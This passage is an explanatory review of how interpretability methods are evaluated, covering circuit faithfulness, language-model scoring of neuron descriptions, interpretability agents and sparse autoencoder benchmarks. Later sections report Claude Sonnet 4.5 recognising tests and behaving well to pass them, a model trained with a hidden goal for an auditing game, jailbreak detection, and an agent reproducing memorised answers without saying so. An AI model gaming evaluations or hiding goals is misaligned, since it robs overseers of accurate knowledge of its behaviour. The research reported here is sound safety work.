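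Some of the variation is therefore legitimate, because different ablations test different things. When researchers replace heads with zeros, the circuit must also work out that a name comes next, which it doesn't have to do when they use averages. But nobody would change the number of sentences or the order of averaging to test something different. A faithfulness score means little unless the paper reports how the researchers calculated it, as Miller and colleagues recommend.

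### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

A more serious problem is that a circuit can fail to reproduce the model's errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 indirect-object sentences, and it chose the wrong name in 884 of them. With the averaging method of ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit made the same choice as the model in 99.5% of the cases the model got right, but in only 15.2% of those it got wrong. In the rest of the cases the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name, since there were only two to choose from. Overall agreement was still almost 99% because the model made so few errors.

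Under the same ablation, circuits found by algorithms reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors. Several of these algorithms are designed to match the model's full output, including its mistakes, so rewarding correct answers can't fully explain the gap.

Zhang and colleagues next searched for the missing parts. They added 63 combinations of a head and a position to the original circuit and tested the result on new sentences. The share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. With comparable random additions, the circuit reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. One missing influence was the sentence's object. When the researchers replaced the information the added heads took from the object, for example "bone", with information from the word "snack", the circuit chose the correct name again in 107 of the 137 newly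 reproduced errors. GPT-2's choice of name can therefore depend partly on what John is giving away, which the three-step method leaves out.

Part of the gap arises because the model's errors are often close calls, where a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers, the gap shrank in several other tasks but remained for every indirect-object circuit. Not every circuit does worse on errors. On a task about documenting Python code, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers.

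The finding matters a great deal for the 2017 argument, in which people read explanations to notice where a system goes wrong. Someone who studied the original circuit would learn how GPT-2 usually succeeds but find few of its failures. The extended circuit repairs this, but it has more than three times as many parts and is presumably harder to follow. Researchers would have to test it on people to learn how much harder.

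More than one circuit may pass every behavioural test. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small models to predict the next step in short logical proofs, then tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero used the same circuit. They selected the ten highest-scoring attention heads in each model, but many heads had equal scores. The circuits shared many heads when a fixed rule broke the ties, and far fewer when the ties were broken at random. A fixed rule can create overlap by itself, because if the same 50 heads tie for the highest score in both models and a program always takes the first ten on the list, the two selections will be identical even if the models work differently.

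When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. Researchers studying the same models on the same task could therefore report that the models share a mechanism or that they don't, depending on which of the two they compare. Sheng and Fu want researchers to state which kind of circuit they extracted, how they selected it and how they compared it with others.

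Some interventions based on their circuits still worked. In the model with fewer weights, they identified parts that the model used for proofs combining several rules but not for single-rule proofs. Disabling those parts lowered the model's accuracy on the combined proofs and left its accuracy on single-rule proofs largely intact.

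## From 2023: language models in place of human test subjects

Testing people on single units was informative but expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate of $25,000 covered one small vision model, whereas GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, had the newer model GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then use it to predict the neuron's output, a test known as forward simulation. Researchers later revived the word-intrusion test for topic models, with a language model instead of a person looking for the intruder.

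### Forward simulation of a neuron

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads the excerpts that activate a neuron most, with the neuron's activity at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A fresh copy of GPT-4 reads only the description and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activity at each token.
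3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

The score is the correlation between the real activities *a* and the predictions *p*:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) ÷ √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activity, and 0 means that they are unrelated to it. Here is an invented example with two competing descriptions of one neuron:

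| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "heavy rain" | Predicted from "camping in bad weather" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| storm | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| drenched | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| our | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tents | 2 | 0 | 10 |

The first description scores 0.83. The second scores only 0.53 because it is too broad and leads the simulator to predict strong activity at "tents".

A description can predict a neuron's activity even if that activity has no effect on the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also used a second score. They replaced the neuron's real activity with the predicted activity and measured how much GPT-2's output changed, relative to the change when they replaced the activity with its average. If the average changes the output by 0.10 and the predictions change it by 0.02, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 0.8. This score takes much more computation than the correlation, so they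 mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

The scores were generally low. According to OpenAI's summary, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and most of those were not very interesting. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147. The researchers also searched that layer for combinations of neurons that are easier to describe, and these averaged 0.718. Scores fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

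Contractors wrote descriptions too, and OpenAI reports that GPT-4's were worse. But the human descriptions also scored low, as *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) notes, and GPT-4's were often too general. A low score can mean that the description is bad, that the neuron has no simple meaning, or that the simulator uses descriptions poorly. The simulator was part of the problem, because it did not perform the task as well as humans.

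### High scores for bad descriptions

Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions more strictly by checking whether each neuron responded to all the text that fitted its description and to nothing else. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. The neurons also had little or no causal influence on how the model handled the concepts in their descriptions.

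A simulator can even score well without a description. The test set for each neuron mixes excerpts that activate it strongly with random ones that mostly don't. Suppose we add a second five-word sentence to the example above, and the neuron is inactive throughout it. A rule that predicts the same activity for every word of the first sentence and none for the second scores 0.56, although nothing in the rule refers to rain.

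Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found this problem in OpenAI's released data, where the strongly activating excerpts come first. A rule that predicted activity in the first five excerpts scored an average of 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4, which read the descriptions, averaged 0.160. Chen chose the rule after seeing the data, so the size of its lead is probably overstated, but a rule that ignores the descriptions should not be able to win a test of them.

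Later pipelines have a similar weakness. One of the cheaper tests, called fuzzing, shows a model some text with certain words marked and asks whether the marked words fit the description. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such tests, most activating examples had the strongest word exactly in the middle. A rule that said "yes" whenever the middle word was marked was right 98% of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating examples, against 84% for the language models. (The stored tests do not record which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software.)

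The models did not necessarily cheat, since they rarely followed the middle word in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also built a fairer test from excerpts cut at random places. On 49 features, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled among the features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019 respectively. Language models can therefore use descriptions to predict activity, but a score means little until researchers compare it with the best rule that ignores the description. Dinu and colleagues had made much the same point by giving people placebo explanations.

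### Finding the intruder

By 2025 many researchers had moved from studying neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, in the hope that each has one meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, wanted to judge how interpretable these features are without also judging a description of them. They thought a feature could be interpretable even if nobody could sum it up in a sentence.

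They adapted the word-intrusion test to passages of text. An evaluator sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to find the fifth, which activates other features but not this one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The active words are highlighted in the four passages, and random words are highlighted in the fifth so that a lack of highlighting doesn't give it away. The four passages activate the feature about equally strongly, which lets researchers test weak activity separately from strong activity.

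On 56 features from a small language model, people found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the activity was strongest. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on each feature in the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human accuracy. People saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features, so their scores were noisy, and a correlation much above 0.85 would have been hard to reach. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar had warned in 2021 that simulated users give over-optimistic results, but in this test Claude usually did somewhat worse than people.

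The human side of the comparison is its weak point, because Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves, and people who study sparse autoencoders may notice patterns that other readers miss. On a smaller set of 40 features, their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude's correlations with them were 0.86 and 0.69. The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, found the intruder only 27% of the time, and its correlation with human accuracy was 0.64.

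Other automatic scores agreed less well with the human results. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection, a test in which a model reads a description of a feature and predicts whether a passage activates it. Both scores depend on how good the description is, so some disagreement is reasonable. But the intruder test is a better way to find out which features people find coherent.

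Like the earlier test it is based on, the intruder test shows little more than whether examples belong together. Its average score also counts every feature equally, although some matter far more to the model than others. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) studied hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features responsible for the most activity were systematically less interpretable than the rest. An autoencoder can therefore get a good average score even when the features users see most often are hard to understand.

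### A reader who already knows the answer

Researchers have also asked language models to judge explanations of ordinary classifiers. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a forward-simulation task to 38 people and ran it 38 times on each of two language models, GPT-4o and the smaller Mistral. A network had classified irises into two species from four measurements of each flower. The judges saw an explanation from LIME, some similar flowers or no explanation, and had to name the species.

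People's and Mistral's accuracy depended on which explanation they had, but GPT-4o's did not. This is probably because every judge also saw the flower's measurements and the average measurements of each species. The instructions said to rely only on the explanation, but a capable model could have worked out the species from the measurements alone, in which case its accuracy is not evidence of whether the explanation helps.

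The judges also rated the explanations. GPT-4o's ratings differed sharply between conditions and were lowest when there was no explanation. But its ratings were nearly identical across 38 runs, while the people's ratings varied a great deal. Running one model 38 times is closer to asking one person 38 times than to recruiting 38 participants, so the tiny p-values don't show how other readers would respond.

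### Simulated users

Other kinds of model can also simulate users. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations* (2022) trained a neural network to do a user's task with different explanations, to find out which were worth testing on people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* points out that the network's results for counterfactual simulation favoured LIME, whereas Hase and Bansal's participants did better with prototypes. The two studies used different materials, so this doesn't refute the simulation, but it shows why a ranking from simulated users needs to be checked with real users on the same task.

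The Sim2Real researchers, who included Doshi-Velez, made such a check. Their simulated user was a decision tree at most two questions deep, trained on ten examples, since a person in a short experiment would not learn much more. One version could take in only the two most important features, like a person in a hurry. The simulations predicted that people would need different explanations for different tasks:

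- To find out whether an AI had used a forbidden feature, they would do best with the most faithful explanation.
- To say whether a change to the input would raise or lower the output, they would do best with explanations that stay much the same for similar inputs.
- To predict the AI's output, they would do equally well with faithful and with sparse explanations, but better with sparse ones under time pressure.

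The researchers then ran the tasks with people, again using imaginary aliens. The simulations had predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanations, and none was reversed in the human results. Seven of the 17 were statistically significant among the 156 people who passed the comprehension checks. When only the better-performing half of each group was counted, 13 were significant.

This is encouraging, but the design favoured agreement. Each group had only about ten people, so the study could have detected only a large reversal. The researchers also deliberately included test questions that the simulated user had answered correctly with the predicted best explanation and wrongly with the others. The results support using simulations to choose candidates for a human study, and suggest that the simulated user resembles someone who has worked out how to use the explanation, which many participants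 had not done.

### Agents that explain circuits

By 2026 language models were doing some of the interpretability research as well as the testing. An agent is a language model that can plan, run code and act on the results. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents circuits that other researchers had already located and asked them what each part did. Their agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, tests it by intervening on the component, and starts again if the hypothesis fails.

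Their benchmark has 84 circuits with 163 components in all. The circuits are semi-synthetic, meaning that researchers trained each small network to carry out a known program, such as counting or sorting, so the correct explanation is known. One circuit computes what fraction of the characters so far are "x", the task Miller and colleagues had used to show how ablation affects a circuit's score.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
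|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the right label out of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task the agent identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest measure to score well on. An agent that gave every component the most common label would be right 44% of the time, and Qwen got 67% of the labels right while describing few components well. The stronger models usually started with sensible hypotheses but went wrong when they had to design and run a test. In a more realistic trial, Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit that adds three numbers in the language model Llama 3 8B.

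Two language models graded the descriptions against the known answers, and the lower grade counted. Two people graded a sample of 68 descriptions as a check. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.83 between the two people and 0.76 between the people and the models. This is good evidence that the models can grade such answers, but it doesn't show that the descriptions help anyone, because the graders compared each description with an answer key rather than using it to predict what the circuit would do.

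Most real circuits have no known correct explanation, so researchers have scored agents by whether they reproduce explanations that human experts published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 this way on six published circuit analyses. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but the researchers found three problems when they looked more closely.

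The published explanation may be wrong or incomplete. For example, researchers had labelled one attention head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, and the agent lost credit for disagreeing. But when Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Scoring only the final answer doesn't measure how the agent reached it. The agent ran about 14 experiments and other tool calls per component and revised its hypotheses as it went. A simpler system received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. The two scored about the same, so the score didn't reflect the agent's testing of whether an explanation held for new inputs, though such testing is much of what makes an explanation believable.

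The agent may also have memorized the published answer or be able to guess it. When asked directly, Claude could list the heads in GPT-2's indirect-object circuit and their roles without running any experiments. Readers of its analysis would have had no reason to suspect this, because the analysis didn't mention it, mostly avoided the original terms, and contained mistakes. For another circuit, Claude guessed an algorithm close to the published one from the task alone. GPT-5, which judged the answers, had also memorized the indirect-object circuit.

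Haklay and colleagues then mixed the agent's experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell a lot once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was using the evidence rather than relying on memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent could still detect the pattern through the noise or because it remembered the answer.

As an alternative, they proposed a test that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good analysis should group together heads that can be swapped. On a scale from −1 to 1, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18 and the experts' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, with the agent's averages mostly in between. The test avoids treating memorised answers as the standard, but it checks only the grouping, so an agent could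 group the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly.

Khan and colleagues avoided much of the trouble by using circuits with known programs and leaving out the indirect-object task. The drawback is that their circuits are tiny, with two components on average.

Agents can also check the research itself. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built one that reads an interpretability study, reruns its code and tests whether the findings extend to new cases. On 30 studies, some by people and some by agents, it agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had found and 51 they had missed. When it was not allowed to run code, agreement dropped to about 45%. Three of the paper's own researchers served as the experts, and only one assessed each study, so nobody knows how often two experts would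 have agreed.

### A cheap human test or another proxy measure

There is a good case that these tests are human-grounded evaluation at a lower price. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed the same tasks for people, and the right answers depend on the network under study rather than the judge's taste. The descriptions are in ordinary English, and Bills and colleagues found that people preferred the ones that scored well. The savings are large. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with an open model would cost $1,300. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), a study of vision models, human ratings cost about $2.20 for each pair of a neuron and a description, so rating 1.5 million descriptions at that price would cost $3.3 million.

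But in Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms these are functionally-grounded evaluations, because no person takes part. A language model has read far more than any human participant, doesn't get tired, and may pick up cues that people would overlook. A description might even help another model predict a neuron's activity in a way that no human reader could follow, a possibility that Bills and colleagues tested. Paulo and Belrose rightly call human evaluation the gold standard and consider a model's evaluation valid only as far as it matches human judgement. A language model's score is a proxy measure, though a more promising one than the number of rules in a list, because it comes from doing a task that people can also do.

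The correlation that researchers usually report is not enough to validate it. Suppose people and a model predict the activity of three features, using descriptions from two methods (the numbers are invented):

| | People, method A | People, method B | Model, method A | Model, method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature | 92% | 88% | 90% | 94% |
| Medium feature | 72% | 68% | 70% | 74% |
| Hard feature | 52% | 48% | 50% | 54% |

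Across the six pairs of feature and method, the correlation between people and the model is 0.97, yet people always do better with method A and the model always does better with method B. The correlation is high because the same features are hard for both. Paulo and Belrose's 0.85 also reflects agreement about features, so it supports using Claude to pick out coherent features but is little evidence about whether Claude could choose between two ways of describing them.

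To settle that, researchers would have to give the same items to the model and to people with no stake in the result. Both would try each item with a description from each method, with a shuffled description and with none. The model could stand in for people if the descriptions that raised its accuracy also raised theirs, and if it ranked the methods about as reliably as a second group of people would. Some of the descriptions should be plausible but false, since a useful substitute has to fail on the same items as people. Researchers would also have to repeat the check for each new model and task. The check need not be large. At $2.20 per neuron-description pair, people could judge two descriptions of each of 500 neurons for $2,200.

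## From 2025: judging features and circuits by whether they help with a task

A feature that makes sense to a reader may still be useless. Until 2025, researchers mostly compared sparse autoencoders by how few features they used and how accurately they reproduced a model's internal activity. Then several groups tested the autoencoders on practical tasks, such as spotting harmful requests or changing what a model writes, and compared them with much simpler methods.

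### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity *x* as a few active features, then rebuilds the activity from them as x̂. A common version of the training objective is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the error in the rebuilt activity and λ is the price of each active feature. Suppose λ is 0.05 (the numbers are invented). An autoencoder with an error of 4 and 50 active features scores 6.5. Another, with an error of 3 and 60 active features, scores 6, so it is better by this measure.

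Neither error nor sparsity depends on what the features mean. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could rebuild every activity pattern perfectly, with one active feature each time, and still provide no insight. Error and sparsity are proxy measures in Doshi-Velez and Kim's (2017) sense, and researchers relied on them without first showing that better scores make the features more useful.

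In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested usefulness directly with two tasks. In concept detection, a method has to tell whether a text expresses a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In steering, it has to make the model bring that concept into its answers. They ran both tasks on two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, using two layers in each and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's published descriptions of the autoencoders' own features.

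A language model rated each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), for relevance to the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is 1.5 for ratings of 2, 2 and 1, and counts as 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept therefore gets nothing.

One of the baselines, difference in means, takes a single subtraction. Researchers average the model's activity over texts that express the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The result is a direction, and they can measure how far a new text's activity points that way or add the direction to the activity to steer the model. These are the average results:

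| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

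The autoencoders did badly at both detection and steering. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, detection improved greatly, but only to about the level of counting words. Steering didn't improve, so a feature that recognises a concept may be poor at producing it.

The comparison put the autoencoders at a disadvantage if Neuronpedia described a feature wrongly, because the test then penalised the feature for failing to produce a concept it never represented. Wu and colleagues accept that the poor results partly reflect the quality of the descriptions.

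Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to correct this. They matched features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. For example, a feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. Steering with the best-matching features came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* but remained below prompting.

This shows that some features influence what their labels describe. It doesn't show that autoencoders in general steer as well as LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches in each set, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts. Their labels were also simpler, and prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen see feature steering as a controlled way of damaging a model, more useful for checking a label than for running a product.

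They also ran a small trial to see whether people would rate the steered answers as a language model does. Danish undergraduates gave some higher ratings than the model did, but there was no clear sign that the model's ratings favoured one steering method over another. A trial that small could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test closer to a real safety problem. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, even those disguised with a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round the model's safeguards.

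The usual tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activity and learns its weights from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a probe built from a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a probe with only a few meaningful inputs is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data than one with thousands of weights.

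They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the test on unfamiliar data. The test examples came from different datasets and used different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar data. A probe that used a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them and did well on similar requests, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

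The researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity, and it too did significantly worse on unfamiliar requests. The autoencoder had apparently lost information needed for the task, so choosing features better would not have been enough.

The autoencoders did help with the data. Their features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket, and the team removed these differences before comparing the probes. Removing them may have made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders, because a linear probe trained on the uncorrected data might have relied on the brackets. Nobody had thought to test for brackets, and this is the kind of discovery that Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped in 2017 explanations would make possible.

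But simpler methods may find such flaws too. *AxBench* had compared the autoencoders with baselines on detection and steering, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, compared them on probing and finding faults in data. Its researchers got similar results without autoencoders when they looked for accidental correlations and poor-quality datasets. Combining autoencoder probes with ordinary ones also did not consistently work better than combining ordinary probes alone. In a post about the work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers suggest that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

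DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders after these results. Smith and colleagues say their own experiment would not have justified this decision by itself, and they are right, because the experiment covered one task on one family of models. The stronger evidence is that several groups looked for tasks where autoencoders beat a simple method and found few.

### Benchmarks without people

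Karvonen and colleagues built a standard set of tests and used it to score more than 200 sparse autoencoders, of seven designs, on eight measures. One measure tests whether a feature keeps related facts apart. Researchers change the features for Paris so that the model places the city in Japan, then check whether it still says people there speak French. Another measure starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to a person's profession. Researchers switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions.

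Autoencoders that reconstructed activity better didn't reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, reconstructed activity slightly less well than some other designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Adding features to most designs improved reconstruction and let language models describe the features more accurately, but it made the features worse at separating concepts.

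The benchmark was an improvement on comparing reconstruction alone, but its scores needed checking too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who had also worked on *SAEBench*, checked six of its measures in three ways:

- **Repeating the test.** Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random choices. One measure of how well features separate classes averaged 0.094, but two single scores had to differ by 0.083 before anyone could trust the difference.
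- **Following training.** Two measures, including the one based on gender and profession, could fall as an autoencoder trained. Anyone who believed them would have preferred an untrained autoencoder.
- **Using a known answer.** Chanin generated artificial activity from 16,384 known features and checked whether autoencoders that recovered them better also scored better. At some settings the gender-and-profession measure gave the better ones lower scores.

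Chanin advises researchers to stop using these two measures to judge autoencoders. This weakens part of the case for the Matryoshka design, whose large leads included one on the gender-and-profession measure. The audit did not cover the measure of "absorption", so the design's lead in avoiding it is unaffected. Absorption happens when, for example, a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on a few of them because more specific features activate instead.

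The audit also compared four close variants of one design, each trained three times. Only seven of 34 scores showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than the chance differences between training runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The reconstruction scores were therefore precise but of doubtful relevance, while more relevant scores were too noisy for small comparisons. The most reliable score that didn't measure reconstruction used 113 datasets instead of the original five, so more data should reduce the noise.

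*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025), covers circuits as well as features. It has four tasks, five models and two competitions. In the circuit competition, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, and the score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against size (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025).

In an invented example, one algorithm's circuits reproduce 60% of the behaviour with a tenth of the model's connections, 90% with half and 100% with all of them. Another algorithm's circuits reproduce 20%, 70% and 100% at the same sizes. If straight lines join each algorithm's points, starting from zero, the areas under them are 0.81 and 0.62. The first algorithm has the larger area because it finds the important connections sooner. Comparing areas also avoids having to choose a single circuit size.

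The other competition tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a 1 in an addition problem. Researchers change the variable at the proposed location and check whether the model's answer changes as it should. A method that learned the location from examples with known values did best, and sparse autoencoder features were no better than the model's raw neurons.

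*MIB* lets researchers compare methods that previously had no common test, but no person reads the circuits, so an algorithm could score well with circuits that nobody can follow. Someone also has to name the variable in advance, so the benchmark can't show whether a method reveals something nobody was looking for. Its faithfulness scores depend on how researchers disable the rest of the model, as the retests of GPT-2's indirect-object circuit showed.

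### DeepMind's pragmatic vision

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a move away from trying to reverse-engineer entire networks and towards problems that matter for the safety of future AI. The team proposes that researchers choose a goal for future models, then find a measurable task on today's models, called a proxy task, that tracks progress towards it. Researchers would try the simplest methods first (prompting, linear probes and reading the model's written reasoning) before any new technique.

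The team argues mainly from its experience with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and found designs with lower reconstruction error, but couldn't say how low the error needed to be or what a small improvement made possible. It learned more by testing predictions, such as the one about unfamiliar harmful requests. The team therefore wants others to judge even the most ambitious reverse-engineering by its results on tasks rather than by its approximation error.

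Its leading example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activity associated with this awareness, and when they subtracted it during the tests, the rate rose to about 8%.

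The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The case is good evidence that a simple intervention can expose a problem that ordinary testing misses. The 8% is less certain as an estimate of how the model would behave outside a test, because changing a model's activity can have side effects. Google DeepMind warns that it is hard to verify whether such a change works because it removes the model's awareness of the test.

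Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy has no obvious place for Anthropic's test. They assumed that a test on a real task would measure how well people do the task with an explanation. Anthropic's researchers used a real task, but they measured what the model did after they intervened, and the test didn't require a separate user to understand anything.

| | Real task | Simplified task or formal measure |
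|---|---|---|
| Researchers measure how people perform | Application-grounded | Human-grounded |
| No separate human user | Tests such as Anthropic's | Functionally-grounded |

The test's result does not depend on what Anthropic's researchers understood, so the test may not be application-grounded even if they count as its users. The DeepMind team stresses that it succeeded despite understanding the model very incompletely, and it doesn't claim that everything it recommends is mechanistic interpretability. The 2017 definition requires that a human can understand the model, so by that definition a successful intervention may not be evidence of interpretability.

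The term "proxy task" also changed meaning. Doshi-Velez and Kim used it for a test without people, such as counting the rules in a list to estimate how well people understand it. DeepMind counts suppressing test awareness in Sonnet 4.5 as a proxy task because it stands in for doing the same in a more capable future model. This kind of proxy task may or may not involve people.

Both kinds of stand-in can mislead, but one is easier to check. Researchers can ask people today whether shorter lists are easier to follow, but they can't yet test whether a method that works on Sonnet 4.5 will work on a future model. The DeepMind team acknowledges the danger and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models whose reasoning openly mentions lying. It would score perfectly on a test made of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends that researchers keep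 looking for ways a method could succeed at their task without serving their goal, which is sensible but relies heavily on researchers to think of those ways themselves.

### Searching for a planted goal

One of Google DeepMind's examples does have human users. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, then had other researchers, who did not know the goal, try to discover it. DeepMind regards this auditing game as a proxy task that is itself about understanding, and lists extracting a hidden goal among the uses of sparse autoencoders.

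The game comes closer to application-grounded evaluation than the benchmarks do. The auditors were researchers doing work that a company might want done before releasing a model, and the people who planted the goal could confirm whether the auditors had found it. The game also fits the 2017 argument unusually well because the auditors had to find a fault that nobody had described to them, whereas the fraud analysts and clinicians in earlier trials mostly judged one case at a time.

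Two differences from a real audit remain. The experimenters knew there was something to find, and a goal deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than one that develops by accident. A company auditing its own model doesn't know whether a hidden goal exists, so it also needs to know how often auditors report one that isn't there. Researchers could measure this by including models with no planted goal.

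Success in such a game is also only weak evidence that a particular tool helps, unless auditors without the tool do worse. Simply searching text by meaning was a good baseline in the game, so finding the goal does not by itself show that anyone needed a sparse autoencoder. A fair comparison would give two groups of auditors the same model, data and time, but give only one group the autoencoder.

### The case for curiosity

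David Bau's essay *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) takes the opposite side. According to Orgad and colleagues, Bau defends curiosity-driven research because nobody yet knows which techniques will lead to useful insights. If so, judging techniques by their present usefulness may eliminate those that would have mattered most.

Some history supports this. Research on how small language models work led to the discovery of induction heads, the components that help GPT-2 detect a repeated name. Orgad and colleagues report that this work later influenced the design of Mamba, a type of language model built differently from the usual ones. A researcher who had to choose a proxy task at the outset would have been unlikely to choose helping to design a rival architecture. Orgad and colleagues also credit an early account of how models store facts with inspiring later methods for editing those facts.

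Such examples show that curiosity can lead to useful results, but not how often it does. Researchers invested heavily in sparse autoencoders partly because they hoped to find a model's true concepts, and a few task-based comparisons in 2023 might have moderated that hope sooner. DeepMind's team allows for curiosity but recommends setting a time limit, then looking for a task to validate whatever was found. Its own limit is an aggressive two weeks, which is probably too short for work like the discovery of induction heads. The team accepts that the right period varies, and a longer limit would answer much of Bau's objection.

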